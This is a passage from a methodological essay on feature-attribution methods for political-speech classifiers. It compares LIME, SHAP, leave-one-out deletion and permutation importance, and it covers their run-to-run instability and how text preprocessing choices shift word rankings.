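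The Shapley values do not change. "Cut" now contributes 0.40 when it is added before "taxes" instead of after it, but this still happens in half of the orders, so each word keeps its 0.20. LIME's default settings give something in between, as the table shows.

| Score of "cut" (same for "taxes") | Both words needed | Either word enough |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out deletion | 0.40 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.20 |
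| LIME, default settings | 0.26 | 0.14 |

These numbers were all calculated exactly and contain no sampling noise, so running the methods for longer would not make them agree. They disagree because leave-one-out deletion measures the effect of removing one word from the full text, Shapley values divide the difference between the classifier's scores for the full and empty texts among the words, and LIME averages over copies of the text, most of which are missing other words too.

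Political speeches contain many near-substitutes. A speaker who attacks high taxes may also mention "taxation", "taxpayers" and "the tax burden", and each is likely to get a low leave-one-out score, which measures the effect of removing one word while the others remain. Shapley values would still credit these words, but would not show whether the classifier needs all of them or only one. Comparing the two scores helps here, because a high Shapley value with a leave-one-out score near zero suggests that other words in the speech provide the same evidence.

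The methods also differ on long phrases, but in the opposite direction. LIME gave each word in the five-word slogan a weight of about 0.14, while leave-one-out deletion gives each word a score of 1 and the Shapley value for each is 0.20.

### Shuffling a word across the corpus

All the scores so far are local. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, class permutation importance as a global method. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests. The researcher takes the table of word counts, shuffles the column for one word, and runs the unchanged classifier on the altered table:

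importance of word j = accuracy on the original table − accuracy after shuffling column j

The score can be the increase in any measure of prediction error. Because the result of a single shuffle depends on chance, *xplainfi* (2026), which presents an R package for such scores, recommends averaging over several shuffles.

Unlike LIME and SHAP, permutation importance uses the speakers' real parties, so a word that the classifier relies on to make wrong predictions can get a negative score. Its scores also have no direction. A high score for "taxes" means that the classifier relies on the word for accuracy, but doesn't show which party the word points to, so permutation importance cannot by itself produce separate "left" and "right" lists. It also requires a column to shuffle, so it suits classifiers based on word counts better than BERT.

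Suppose the toy classifier that needs both "cut" and "taxes" is tested on 100 speeches. Fifty are by conservatives and contain both words, and the other 50 contain neither. If the classifier names the conservative party whenever the probability exceeds 50%, it labels every speech correctly. Shuffling "cut" across the speeches removes it from about 25 conservative speeches, which are then misclassified. The other party's speeches are still labeled correctly because they lack "taxes". Accuracy falls from 100% to about 75%, so the permutation importance of "cut" is about 25 percentage points, and "taxes" gets the same. "Families" gets 0 because its 0.10 never moves a probability across 50%.

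The classifier that needs only one of the words still labels the conservative speeches correctly after "cut" is shuffled, but about 25 of the other speeches gain "cut" and are mislabeled as conservative. Each word's importance is again 25 points. A third classifier that used only "cut" would lose 50 points when "cut" is shuffled and none when "taxes" is shuffled.

These three classifiers agree on the label of all 100 real speeches. The first two make errors only on speeches that contain one of the words without the other, and the data contains no such speeches. The scores therefore depend on how each classifier handles texts it would never be given.

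### Why shuffling inflates words that go together

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) argues against shuffling mainly because it makes the model extrapolate. If two features usually occur together, shuffling one of them creates combinations that the model never saw in training, and its predictions for those combinations may have little to do with the real relationship. The paper's example is a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men.

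"Climate" and "change" are one such pair. Suppose 30% of speeches contain both words and the rest contain neither. Shuffling "climate" leaves about 42% of speeches with one word but not the other. Suppose also that only "climate" really distinguishes the parties. A random forest cannot easily learn this, because the two words carry the same information in the training data. Some of its trees split on "climate" and others on "change". The trees make the same predictions on real speeches but different ones on shuffled speeches, so "change" also gets a high score.

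Hooker and colleagues tested the argument on simulated data, where the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When the features were independent, random forests, small neural networks and linear models all ranked them in order of weight. The researchers then gave the first two features, both with a weight of 1, a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks now ranked this pair above the three other features with the same weight, and often above the one with a weight of 1.2. More data reduced the pair's inflated importance, but at high correlations it persisted even with 5,000 observations.

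The linear models kept the correct order throughout. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected score is proportional to the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, regardless of correlations between features. The inflation therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model. Many words in speeches are correlated. A logistic regression on word counts should be less affected than a random forest because it is linear in its log-odds, although people who use logistic regression can usually just read its coefficients.

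How much this matters depends on what the list is for. Hooker and colleagues want to learn about the relationship in the data, and for that purpose an inflated score is an error. They distinguish this from a "model audit", which only summarises how a fixed model behaves. In an audit, the high score for "change" is accurate in a narrow sense, because the forest does respond to the word when "climate" is absent. But the list would still mislead a reader who takes it as a guide to real speeches.

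SHAP can run into the same trouble when it fills in missing values from other rows of a table. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a dataset of Boston house prices. A regression model with interaction terms predicted a price of $6,000 for one house, and SHAP assigned a value of $448,000 to the property tax rate, offset by large negative values for other features. To compute that value, SHAP had run the model on impossible houses, including one with a predicted price of about −$1 million. The SHAP values still added up correctly, so satisfying the efficiency axiom did not prevent the problem.

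Hooker and colleagues write that LIME should avoid extrapolation because it queries the model near real data. This is less reassuring for text, because the altered copies of a text that LIME makes by default lose about half their distinct words.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is conditional permutation importance, which draws the new value for "climate" from its distribution given the other words in the speech, so a speech with "change" would nearly always keep "climate". Another is to remove the word from the data, retrain the classifier, and measure how much accuracy falls. A third is to shuffle the word's column and then retrain. Hooker and colleagues showed that all three methods measure the same quantity under squared error and with ideal models.

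Retraining without a word and conditional shuffling also share a drawback, which is that a word looks useless when another word can replace it. In the 100 speeches, a classifier retrained without "cut" would use "taxes" and still be right every time, so the importance of "cut" would be 0. The importance of "taxes" would be 0 for the same reason. Conditional shuffling gives the same result, because "taxes" determines whether "cut" is present. Leave-one-out deletion has the same problem, but here it applies across a whole corpus.

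Researchers disagree about whether this underestimation is acceptable. Hooker and colleagues prefer it to extrapolation, and think it best to both draw conditional replacements and retrain the model. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider underestimation just as serious as extrapolation. Their alternative changes a feature in small steps from values that occur in the data and adds up the effects, which avoids both problems without retraining. It suits quantities such as temperature or income, but not a word that most speeches use once or not at all, because its count can't change in small steps.

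I think Zhu and Apley are right about the danger for a list of party words. A list that omitted both "climate" and "change" because each predicts the other would leave out what many readers want to know.

Retraining can also make features that add no information look important if the researcher shuffles them without regard to the other features. Hooker and colleagues added noise features that correlated with real ones but contained no extra information about the outcome. A statistical test at the 5% level should have declared them important about 5% of the time, but with plain shuffling and retraining it did so far more often, especially when there were many noise features. When they drew replacements from the true conditional distribution, the rate was close to 5%.

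That distribution is rarely known, so conditional methods need a second model to estimate it. A common shortcut is to predict the feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that this relies on the restrictive assumption that the errors are independent of the other features. Word counts violate it. Suppose "change" occurs 0.95 times on average in speeches with "climate" and 0.10 times in speeches without it. A speech with "climate" but not "change" has an error of −0.95. Moving that error to a speech without "climate" would give it −0.85 occurrences of "change".

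Borgonovo and colleagues propose a way to avoid impossible values like this. They first convert each feature's values to ranks and map them onto a normal distribution. They then predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors, and map the results back, so every new value lies within the range of the original data. They prove that the shuffled data follow the same distribution as the real data if the dependence between features follows a Gaussian copula, a model that links features through a joint normal distribution.

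When they repeated the ten-feature test, the correct conditional score was 0.033 for each of the two correlated features and 0.176 for each of the three others of equal weight. The new method came close to these values for linear models and neural networks but was less precise for random forests. Plain shuffling raised the pair's scores above what they would be if the features were independent only in the random forests, not in the neural networks, which qualifies the original finding.

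On the Boston data, plain shuffling gave one zoning variable a score of about 220 in the regression model, more than twice the variance of the house prices. The restricted shuffle reduced the score to 0.72. A second method by the same researchers, which uses artificial copies of the features called knockoffs, reduced it only to 54. For the random forest, the restrictions made little difference. The size of the problem and the effectiveness of the fixes therefore vary a lot between models.

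This may not carry over well to words. Most words are absent from most speeches, so thousands of speeches tie for the same rank on a given word, and a normal distribution does not naturally model such ties. Estimating how each of 10,000 words depends on the other 9,999 is also much harder than doing so for 13 features of a house. Retraining avoids this estimation but would require training 10,000 classifiers, which is feasible for logistic regression but hardly feasible for BERT.

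*TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether extrapolation has inflated a permutation score. In its simulations, plain and conditional scores were similar for independent features, but plain scores were much higher for correlated ones. *xplainfi* also includes relative feature importance, a compromise between the two kinds of score, in which the researcher chooses which features the shuffled values must stay consistent with. For example, a researcher could keep "climate" consistent with "change" and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

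Treating an obvious pair of words as one feature takes less work. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing or shuffling two features jointly and retraining as the most reliable check on whether they are substituting for each other. Even without retraining, shuffling the "cut" and "taxes" columns together in the 100 speeches creates no speech with only one of the words. The joint importance is 50 points for all three classifiers, as one would hope for models that agree on every real speech. The joint score doesn't show which of the two words each classifier uses, and someone has to choose the pairs, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million.

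## Why do repeated runs on one text rank its words differently?

Running LIME twice on the same speech, with the same classifier and settings, usually gives slightly different word weights because each run deletes a different random selection of words. KernelSHAP's weights can vary too, because it also samples altered copies of the text. Leave-one-out deletion gives the same weights every time because it removes each word exactly once.

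*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, counts many things as instability, including changes in the input, the classifier and the random sampling. It notes that a user who sees an explanation change cannot tell which of these caused it. If the user repeats a run with everything but the sampling fixed, any change must come from the sampling.

### Words with similar weights swap first

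Suppose that two words in a long speech would have weights of 0.020 and 0.015 if LIME could use unlimited copies. A copy helps show which weight is larger only if it contains exactly one of the two words. With LIME's default way of deleting words, about a third of the copies do, so of n copies, about n/6 keep only the first word and about n/6 keep only the second.

The difference between the two weights is roughly the difference between the classifier's average probabilities in these two groups, after allowing for the other words. Let σ be the leftover error, meaning the typical distance between the classifier's probability for a copy and the surrogate's prediction. The standard error of the difference is then about

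√(σ²/(n/6) + σ²/(n/6)) = σ√(12/n)

This is an illustration, not a published result. It uses large-text averages from Mardaoui and Garreau, leaves out the closeness scores, and assumes the leftover error is equally large for all copies.

With σ = 0.1 and the default 5,000 copies, the standard error is 0.0049, almost as large as the gap of 0.005, so LIME would put the two words in the wrong order in about 15% of runs. The table shows how this rate changes with the gap and the number of copies.

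| Gap between true weights | Wrong order, 500 copies | Wrong order, 5,000 copies | Copies needed for a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 37% | 15% | 26,000 |
| 0.010 | 26% | 2% | 6,500 |
| 0.020 | 10% | under 0.01% | 1,600 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of copies needed. Two runs also disagree with each other more often than either is wrong. For the closest pair, two runs of 5,000 copies would give opposite orders about 26% of the time. Weighting the copies by LIME's default closeness scores makes the rankings slightly less reliable, because copies with many missing words then contribute little. The 12 in the formula becomes about 16, and the 15% chance that a single run gets the order wrong becomes about 19%.

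Repeated runs differ because the surrogate misses something about the classifier, such as an effect that needs two words together, and its errors average out differently in each sample. The classifier adds no randomness. If its probability were a sum of fixed amounts, one for each word, the surrogate would fit every copy and all runs would agree, apart from a tiny effect of the ridge penalty. An error of 0.1 is not extreme, since the surrogate for "cut taxes for families" was off by exactly that much on every copy.

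*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) supports the point about near-ties. It measures how far apart the scores of neighbouring features lie across repeated runs. In simulations with five and ten features, the lists of top features were more stable when the scores were further apart.

A run that gives the two words weights of 0.017 and 0.018 has their order wrong, but both weights are nearly right. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, argues that only one of several differing explanations can be the true rationale, so an unstable method must be producing some false ones. This seems too strict for near-ties. Publishing ranks without weights causes much of the damage, because readers cannot then see how small the gap was.

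### A theorem too loose to set the sample size

The proof by Mardaoui and Garreau that LIME's weights settle down also gives a number of copies that is sure to be enough. Write β̂ for the list of weights from one run and β for the fixed values they approach. Let the classifier's output never exceed M in size (for a probability, M is 1), and let the text have d distinct words. For a tolerated error ε smaller than M and a tolerated failure rate η, the distance between β̂ and β is at least ε with probability no more than η, provided that n is at least a constant times

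max{M² d⁹ e^(10/ν²), M d⁵ e^(5/ν²)} × log(8d/η) / ε²

The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default, so the factor e^(10/ν²) is e^160, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. For a text of 30 distinct words, the factor d⁹ multiplies this by about 2 × 10¹³. Nobody could run a classifier that many times, and Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that n would have to be "unreasonably large" for long texts or small bandwidths.

Far fewer copies than the bound requires may be enough. In the paper's tests on short restaurant reviews, the default 5,000 kept the weights close to their predicted values. So the bound establishes that LIME converges, but it can't help a researcher choose between 5,000 copies and 50,000. It also covers only the weights, so two words whose true weights differ by less than ε can still swap ranks when the guarantee holds.

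### Scoring how similar two rankings are

A report that two runs are "80% similar" means little unless it names the measure. The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words two lists share by the number that appear on at least one of them, regardless of how the words are ranked. Two top-five lists with four words in common score 4/6, or 0.67.

Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, does take order into account. It looks at the top word of each list, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, and gives less weight to each further step:

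RBO = (1 − p) × Σₖ p^(k−1) × (share of the top k words that both lists contain)

The number p lies between 0 and 1. A low p puts nearly all the weight on the first few words, and a high p spreads it further down the ranking.

Suppose three invented runs give these lists:

- **Run 1:** taxes, welfare, pensions, schools, police
- **Run 2:** welfare, taxes, pensions, schools, migration
- **Run 3:** taxes, welfare, pensions, migration, crime

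The table compares the second and third runs with the first. Each score is the RBO divided by 1 − p⁵, the highest RBO that two five-word lists can have.

| Compared with run 1 | Jaccard | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Run 3 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Run 2 is the closer match by the Jaccard index, but run 3 is closer by RBO because its first three words are in the same order. The Jaccard index is more relevant to someone publishing an unordered set of party words, while RBO is more relevant to someone writing about "the most partisan word".

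Similarity measures can differ even more on real examples. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares LIME's explanations of a patient's message before and after two small wording changes. The similarity was 0.10 by one measure and 0.90 by another. The low score came from what the paper calls Kendall's tau distance, although its printed formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. One new word at the top pushes every other word down a place, so this count can show total disagreement between nearly identical lists. When Burger, Walter and colleagues used this measure to search for rewordings that disrupt an explanation, the search appeared to succeed 95% to 100% of the time. They attribute this to LIME's own sampling noise, which was wrongly counted as an effect of the rewording.

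To compare more than two runs, researchers often average over pairs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) computes Spearman's rank correlation for every pair of runs and takes the mean, so ten runs give 45 comparisons. Rank correlation requires all runs to score the same items. On a long text, it also gives the many words in the middle of the ranking as much weight as the few at the top, although most readers see only the top words.

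### Repeated runs on text classifiers

The most detailed measurements on text come from Burger, Chen and Le (2023) and cover BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each ranking with one made from the default 5,000. The mean similarity was 82% for texts labelled for gender bias (11 tokens on average), 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms (29 tokens) and 71.5% for film reviews (230 tokens). Even small changes in the number of copies produced clearly different explanations for the film reviews when there were fewer than about 4,000 copies.

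The two runs in each of these comparisons used different numbers of copies, so the figures do not quite measure repeatability. The same paper also includes plain repeats on unchanged texts, as a baseline for another experiment. With 4,500 copies per film review, 82% to 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five. Their order was less stable. The rank correlation between the two top fives, with negative values counted as zero, averaged 0.66 for DistilBERT, 0.52 for BERT and 0.48 for RoBERTa.

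Burger and colleagues suggest that long texts need more copies to fit a good surrogate. Under the swap formula, the noise in comparing two given words hardly depends on the length of the text. But a long text has more words to rank, many with similar weights, which may be another reason its ranking varies between runs. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), LIME's stability on recorded sequences of process steps also fell as the sequences got longer. The correlation between length and stability was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for a classifier made of decision trees.

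The software probably added some of the noise in the 2023 study. Burger and colleagues used ELI5's TextExplainer, which turns each probability into ten randomly drawn labels before it fits the surrogate. For a copy with a probability of 50%, the share of positive labels among ten draws has a standard deviation of 0.16, larger than the leftover error of 0.1 assumed above. The original LIME library uses the probabilities directly, so its runs may agree more closely than these figures suggest.

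Averages also hide large differences between texts. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a simple word-based classifier to tell electronics newsgroup posts from cryptography posts, then ran LIME 100 times on each of two posts. For one post, all 100 runs selected the same three words: "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For the other, the selected words were mostly uninformative. When the task was to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, different runs could select different words for the same post. A researcher who wants to quote one speech therefore learns little about the stability of its word weights from an average over the whole corpus.

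### Tables, images and newer models

The same swaps occur with tabular data. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) generated 100 explanations of one breast cancer prediction by a random forest, using 1,000 copies for each. Only three of the top five features appeared in every run, and even those three changed order. In a set of 20 repeats, the same two features always ranked highest but not always in the same order, so the average Jaccard index was 1.0 for the top two features and 0.61 for the top feature alone.

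Agreement was much worse for a recurrent neural network with 600 inputs, trained to predict sepsis. The average Jaccard index ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, depending on the patient and the length of the list. A thousand copies is a small sample for fitting a surrogate with 600 candidate features.

Recent studies of smaller problems found more stable rankings. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), two LIME runs with different seeds had a rank correlation of 0.944 on tabular data. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and reported a Kendall's W of 0.889 for the ten most important regions. Kendall's W ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and with ten runs, 0.889 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88. A parliamentary speech has hundreds of distinct words, so LIME would probably rank them less consistently.

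Newer language models need more computation to score each altered copy of a text, which tempts researchers to use fewer copies. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to score 100 adjectives in prompts, with 200 samples for each of 285 questions, or 57,000 calls per model. The estimates were precise enough to identify the adjectives with large effects, but noisier for those in the middle of the ranking.

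Some studies of BERT-type classifiers still use small samples too. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) limited KernelSHAP to 100 evaluations per text. If a text has more than 100 tokens, this gives KernelSHAP fewer data points than weights to estimate.

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) compares BERT with newer models such as Llama, but its scores do not measure sampling noise because it alters the input between explanations and mostly uses leave-one-out deletion.

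### More copies and averaged runs

Drawing ten times as many copies reduces the noise by a factor of about three, according to the swap formula. Averaging the weights from ten runs reduces it by practically the same amount as one run ten times as long, and also shows how much each weight varies between runs. For the pair with weights of 0.020 and 0.015, averaging ten runs of 5,000 copies would reduce the chance of a wrong order from 15% to less than 0.1%.

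Averaging works best if every run scores all the words. By default LIME reports only ten words, so a word that appears in six of ten runs has no weight in the other four. Averaging only the six would overstate the word's importance, because it appears mainly in runs where chance made its weight larger.

Ten default runs on each of the Austrian speeches would take about 4.4 billion queries. *Green LIME* (2025) criticises methods that rely on many runs because they require so much computation.

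In *The best way to select features?*, Man and Chan (2020) repeatedly applied LIME, SHAP and permutation importance to random forests on tabular data. The selected features varied less as they averaged more runs, but some variation remained, and the three methods did not necessarily select the same features. Permutation importance was the least stable.

One much-cited result seems to show that even large samples fail to make rankings stable. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME on an image with 16,384 copies and two different seeds, and the Jaccard index was still below 0.4. They attribute this to LIME's closeness scores. In the formula they give for images, with 20 regions and a bandwidth of 0.25, a copy with half its regions missing has a score of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Nearly all copies then have almost no influence, and the ridge penalty determines the weights. Their solution is to draw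 copies near the original instead of drawing them everywhere and discounting most of them.

This diagnosis does not apply to LIME's default settings for text, where a copy with half its words missing still gets a proximity weight of 0.50. A researcher who sets a much smaller bandwidth could have the same problem.

### Adaptive samples and confidence intervals

S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, decides during the run how many copies it needs. It builds the list one feature at a time. At each step it takes the feature most strongly correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained, and tests whether that feature's lead over the runner-up would survive a fresh sample. If the lead is too small, S-LIME calculates a new sample size and starts again:

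n′ = n × (z required / z observed)²

Here z is the lead divided by its standard error. If 5,000 copies give a z of 1 and the required z is 1.645 (for a 5% error rate), S-LIME would increase the number of copies to about 13,500.

S-LIME, using at most 10,000 copies, raised the Jaccard index for the top breast cancer feature from 0.61 to 1.0, and for the top five from 0.59 to 0.85. On the sepsis network, with up to 100,000 copies, it scored between 0.78 and 1.0. Ordinary LIME had only 1,000 copies in these comparisons, so much of the gain may come from the larger samples alone. S-LIME's advantage is that it uses larger samples only where the order is in doubt.

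The search for a large enough sample needs an upper limit, because if two words have equal weights, no sample size will show which ranks first and the search could go on forever. Zhou and colleagues did not test the method on text. Their procedure also assumes that features enter the list one by one, while the LIME library's default ten-word explanation keeps the words with the largest coefficients, so a researcher would have to adapt the test.

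Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, apply a similar idea to Shapley values. Suppose that two features have estimated values φᵢ and φⱼ, and that single samples of these values have variances sᵢ² and sⱼ². The number of samples needed for each feature is then about

n′ = (z / (φᵢ − φⱼ))² × (sᵢ² + sⱼ²)

As in the swap formula, the gap is squared in the denominator. The StableSHAP algorithm draws new samples only for the two features whose order is uncertain. For one record in a census dataset, it used only the first 100 samples for the top feature, which led by a wide margin.

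Goldwasser and Hooker also provide a test for existing rankings, which starts at the top and stops at the first rank it cannot confirm. On a dataset of German credit applications, at the 5% level, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. They also adjusted S-LIME to allow for several tests in a row. On two of five datasets, the stricter version could not confirm a full top five for all the inputs they tried. A researcher who publishes the top 20 words of a speech makes a much stronger claim than these tests could support for tables with 12 to 30 features.

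Confidence intervals present the same information without a yes-or-no verdict. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) fits a Bayesian surrogate, which gives a range of likely values for each weight, and chooses the copies that should narrow these ranges most. In its spam example, colours show the direction of each word's effect and thicker borders show greater uncertainty. On two tabular datasets, its 90% intervals were narrower than those of two earlier Bayesian versions of LIME. But a narrow 90% interval is useful only if such intervals contain the right value about 90% of the time, which their width does not show. For ranking two words, an interval for the difference between their weights is better than a separate interval for each, because the errors in the weights can be related.

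Some variants avoid the problem by changing what they explain. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes DLIME, which replaces the random copies with a cluster of similar examples from the training data and so gives the same answer every time. Zhou and colleagues object that this requires access to the training data and works poorly where there are few similar examples. Speeches would often have few, because they rarely share most of their words. Another variant, OptiLIME, searches for a bandwidth that balances stability against a close fit to the classifier. But it does not reduce the noise at any given bandwidth, and changing the bandwidth also changes the weights that LIME is meant to estimate.

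### What a fixed seed does

A random seed is a number that determines which random values a program draws. Fixing the seed makes LIME give the same ranking on every run, which is useful for checking someone's code but doesn't make the ranking more accurate. If a run had a 37% chance of putting two words in the wrong order, everyone who repeats the analysis with the same seed gets the same order, whether it is right or wrong.

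In the public notebook *ELI5 and GPT-2*, Doiron (2019) trained a classifier to label tweets "known weird" or "less weird". He used TextExplainer, with 500 copies and the seed 101, to explain its predictions for two texts, one of which he made up ("Green new deal is the best bro, bring it on"). Anyone who reruns this code with the same software should get the same highlighted words, so they would have to change the seed to find out whether the highlights depend on it.

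For a text this short, it is better to query the classifier on every possible shortened version. The text's ten distinct words allow only 1,024 versions, including the full text and the empty one. Querying them all would take about twice as many calls as the notebook used, and a surrogate fitted to the resulting probabilities would have no sampling noise. This becomes impractical at around 20 distinct words, which allow more than a million versions.

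A seed also controls only the explainer's randomness. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, scored parts of prompts by deleting them one at a time, which involves no random sampling. But they could access the GPT and Gemini models in their comparison only through the providers' interfaces. A provider may update a hosted model, so a political scientist who uses one as the classifier cannot be sure it stays fixed. An update could change the word weights between runs even with the same seed, text and code.

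## How do text preparation and settings change the ranking?

Two researchers who run LIME on the same speech can get different rankings if they prepare the text differently or choose different settings. Even unlimited perturbed copies of the speech, which would remove all sampling noise, would not settle the disagreement, because the researchers have asked slightly different questions.

Changing how the text is prepared before training changes the classifier. If a researcher removes stop words and retrains, the new classifier has different coefficients and may give the speech a different probability. The explainer's settings affect only which altered copies of the speech the classifier receives and how the software summarises the results, so the classifier stays the same.

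### Preparation before training

Lower-casing merges "Labour", the British party, with "labour", meaning work. The classifier then learns one coefficient for both, and a reader cannot tell whether the word was ranked because of attacks on the party or talk of labour costs. Keeping the capitals separates most uses, but not all, because a sentence like "Labour costs are rising" also capitalises the word. BERT comes in cased and uncased versions, so anyone who fine-tunes it makes this choice when they pick a version.

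Stemming, which cuts off word endings, can merge words that have little to do with each other. The Porter stemmer, a common set of stemming rules, turns both "conservative" and "conservation" into "conserv". A speech about wetland conservation would then share a feature with a speech about the Conservative Party. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) warns that merging distinct words can alter a classifier's results. Stemming also moves words up the list when it works as intended. "Tax", "taxes" and "taxed" might each rank in the middle as separate words, but near the top as a single stem.

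Lemmatising replaces a word with its dictionary form, which often requires context. "Left" should become "leave" in "she left the chamber" but not in "the left opposes the bill". Some researchers now use language models for this. *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing* (2025) found that they reproduced the output of traditional tools with up to 97% accuracy for stop-word removal, 82% for lemmatising and 74% for stemming. Those figures measure agreement with the older tools, so a model would be marked wrong for keeping "left" in "the left" if the tool had changed it to "leave".

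Stop-word removal deletes words before they can be ranked. The Swedish classifier relied partly on "också" (also), which a stop-word list would have hidden. Standard lists also contain words with political uses, such as "bill" and "interest" in scikit-learn's English list.

In *Stop Removing Stopwords*, Dickinson (2026) tested whether removing stop words improves accuracy. He trained logistic regression on words and phrases from US Supreme Court opinions for two tasks, telling liberal from conservative decisions and telling constitutional cases from others. Removing the words on three standard lists lowered the F1 score in all twelve comparisons. On the ideology task, F1 fell by 0.005 to 0.017 from about 0.68. None of the losses was statistically significant, and the comparisons overlap heavily, so the results are weak evidence that removal does harm, but they don't support removing stop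 words by default.

Dickinson's examples show how removing stop words changes the features. "Cruel and unusual punishment" has four words, so a classifier that uses phrases of up to three words cannot include it. Without "and", "cruel unusual punishment" becomes a feature and could appear in a ranking. The US Constitution also has a Privileges and Immunities Clause and a separate Privileges or Immunities Clause, and a classifier trained without "and" and "or" cannot tell their names apart.

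Dickinson also retrained the classifier without each of 18,575 words in turn. Removing "and" raised F1 by 0.0019 on the ideology task, while removing "or" lowered it by the same amount. He attributes the difference to the phrases that each removal creates and destroys. But chance may explain part of it, because the typical measurement error was about 0.0009, and his repeat test found that the words' true effects differ by less than the method can detect.

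Including phrases as features can also change the ranking. If "climate" and "change" occur only together in a corpus, a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, trained on single-word counts, would give each word about half of their total effect. If the researcher adds the phrase "climate change" as a third feature, each of the three gets about a third. "Climate" could then fall below "pensions" even though the speeches are the same.

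Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, examined how preprocessing choices affect methods that look for patterns in political texts without using labels. They found "profound effects" on the results of real models for real data, and argued that political theory is usually too vague to show which version of a corpus a researcher should prefer. Seven yes-or-no choices allow 128 versions. Their software, preText, estimates how sensitive the findings from a given dataset are likely to be to these choices.

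Dickinson's results suggest that accuracy is often not enough to choose between text preparations, even for a party classifier, which has labels to test against. His preparations gave classifiers with different features and almost the same score. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) reports something similar for numeric data, where the choice of scaling barely affected the classifiers' predictions but substantially changed how accurately LIME and SHAP explained logistic regression. A more useful check for a word list is to train the classifier under several defensible preparations and see which words rank high under all of them.

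### When the explainer and the classifier split text differently

An explainer usually splits the raw speech into words by its own rules, which may differ from the classifier's. According to DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, this Python wrapper around LIME splits at every character other than a letter, digit or underscore, so "centre-right" becomes "centre" and "right". If the explainer then removes all occurrences of a word together, the "right" in "centre-right" and the "right" in "the right to strike" share one weight.

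Capital letters can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a logistic regression on lower-cased word counts has a coefficient of 0.5 for "labour", and a speech contains "Labour" three times and "labour" once. LIME keeps the capitals, so it treats these as two words. If it explained the log-odds, it would give "Labour" a weight of 1.5 and "labour" a weight of 0.5. A reader might conclude that the classifier distinguishes the Labour Party from "labour" meaning work, but it cannot, because its input is lower-cased.

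Transformers split text in a third way, into tokens. Interpreto lets the user choose between tokens, words and sentences, with words as the default. Scoring the tokens of "arbetsmarknadspolitik" separately and adding the scores, as Ghosh did for the words in her study, may not give the same result as deleting the whole word. If the classifier can still recognise the topic when any one token is missing, each token scores close to zero in leave-one-out deletion, but deleting the whole word may have a large effect.

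In long speeches, LIME can also give weights to words that the classifier never received in the original prediction. If a researcher cuts a 900-token speech at BERT's limit of 512 tokens, the closing words cannot affect that prediction. But a copy that LIME makes by deleting half the words has only about 450 tokens, so the surviving closing words fit and can affect the prediction for that copy. The researcher can avoid this by shortening the speech before running LIME, so that it explains only the part that the classifier receives.

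### Deleting a word, masking it, or removing one occurrence

Deleting a word makes its neighbours adjacent, which can create a phrase that affects the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier adds 0.30 to the probability of a conservative party whenever a text contains the phrase "cut spending", and the speaker says "cut public spending". Deleting "public" creates the phrase and raises the probability by 0.30, so in leave-one-out deletion "public" scores −0.30, while "cut" and "spending" both score 0. "Public" would then appear in the ranking as a left-wing word, although the classifier has no rule about it. If the explainer replaces "public" with a placeholder instead, the phrase does not form and "public" also scores 0.

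For BERT, the choice between deleting and masking a word matters even without explicit phrases. Deleting "not" from "we will not raise taxes" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while masking it leaves the kind of gap BERT has learned to fill. The score for "not" therefore measures the effect of reversing the promise if the word is deleted, and of making the promise unclear if it is masked.

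According to the source code of ferret, a library for explaining transformers, masking words and removing them give different results. ferret has a setting to choose between the two, but the removal option only returns an error, so its users get masking. ELI5 deletes words by default and lets the user supply a placeholder to keep the number of tokens constant. Placeholders can affect the results too. The original LIME library uses "UNKWORDZ", an unusual string that a transformer may split into several tokens. In a long speech, these extra tokens can push later words past the length limit.

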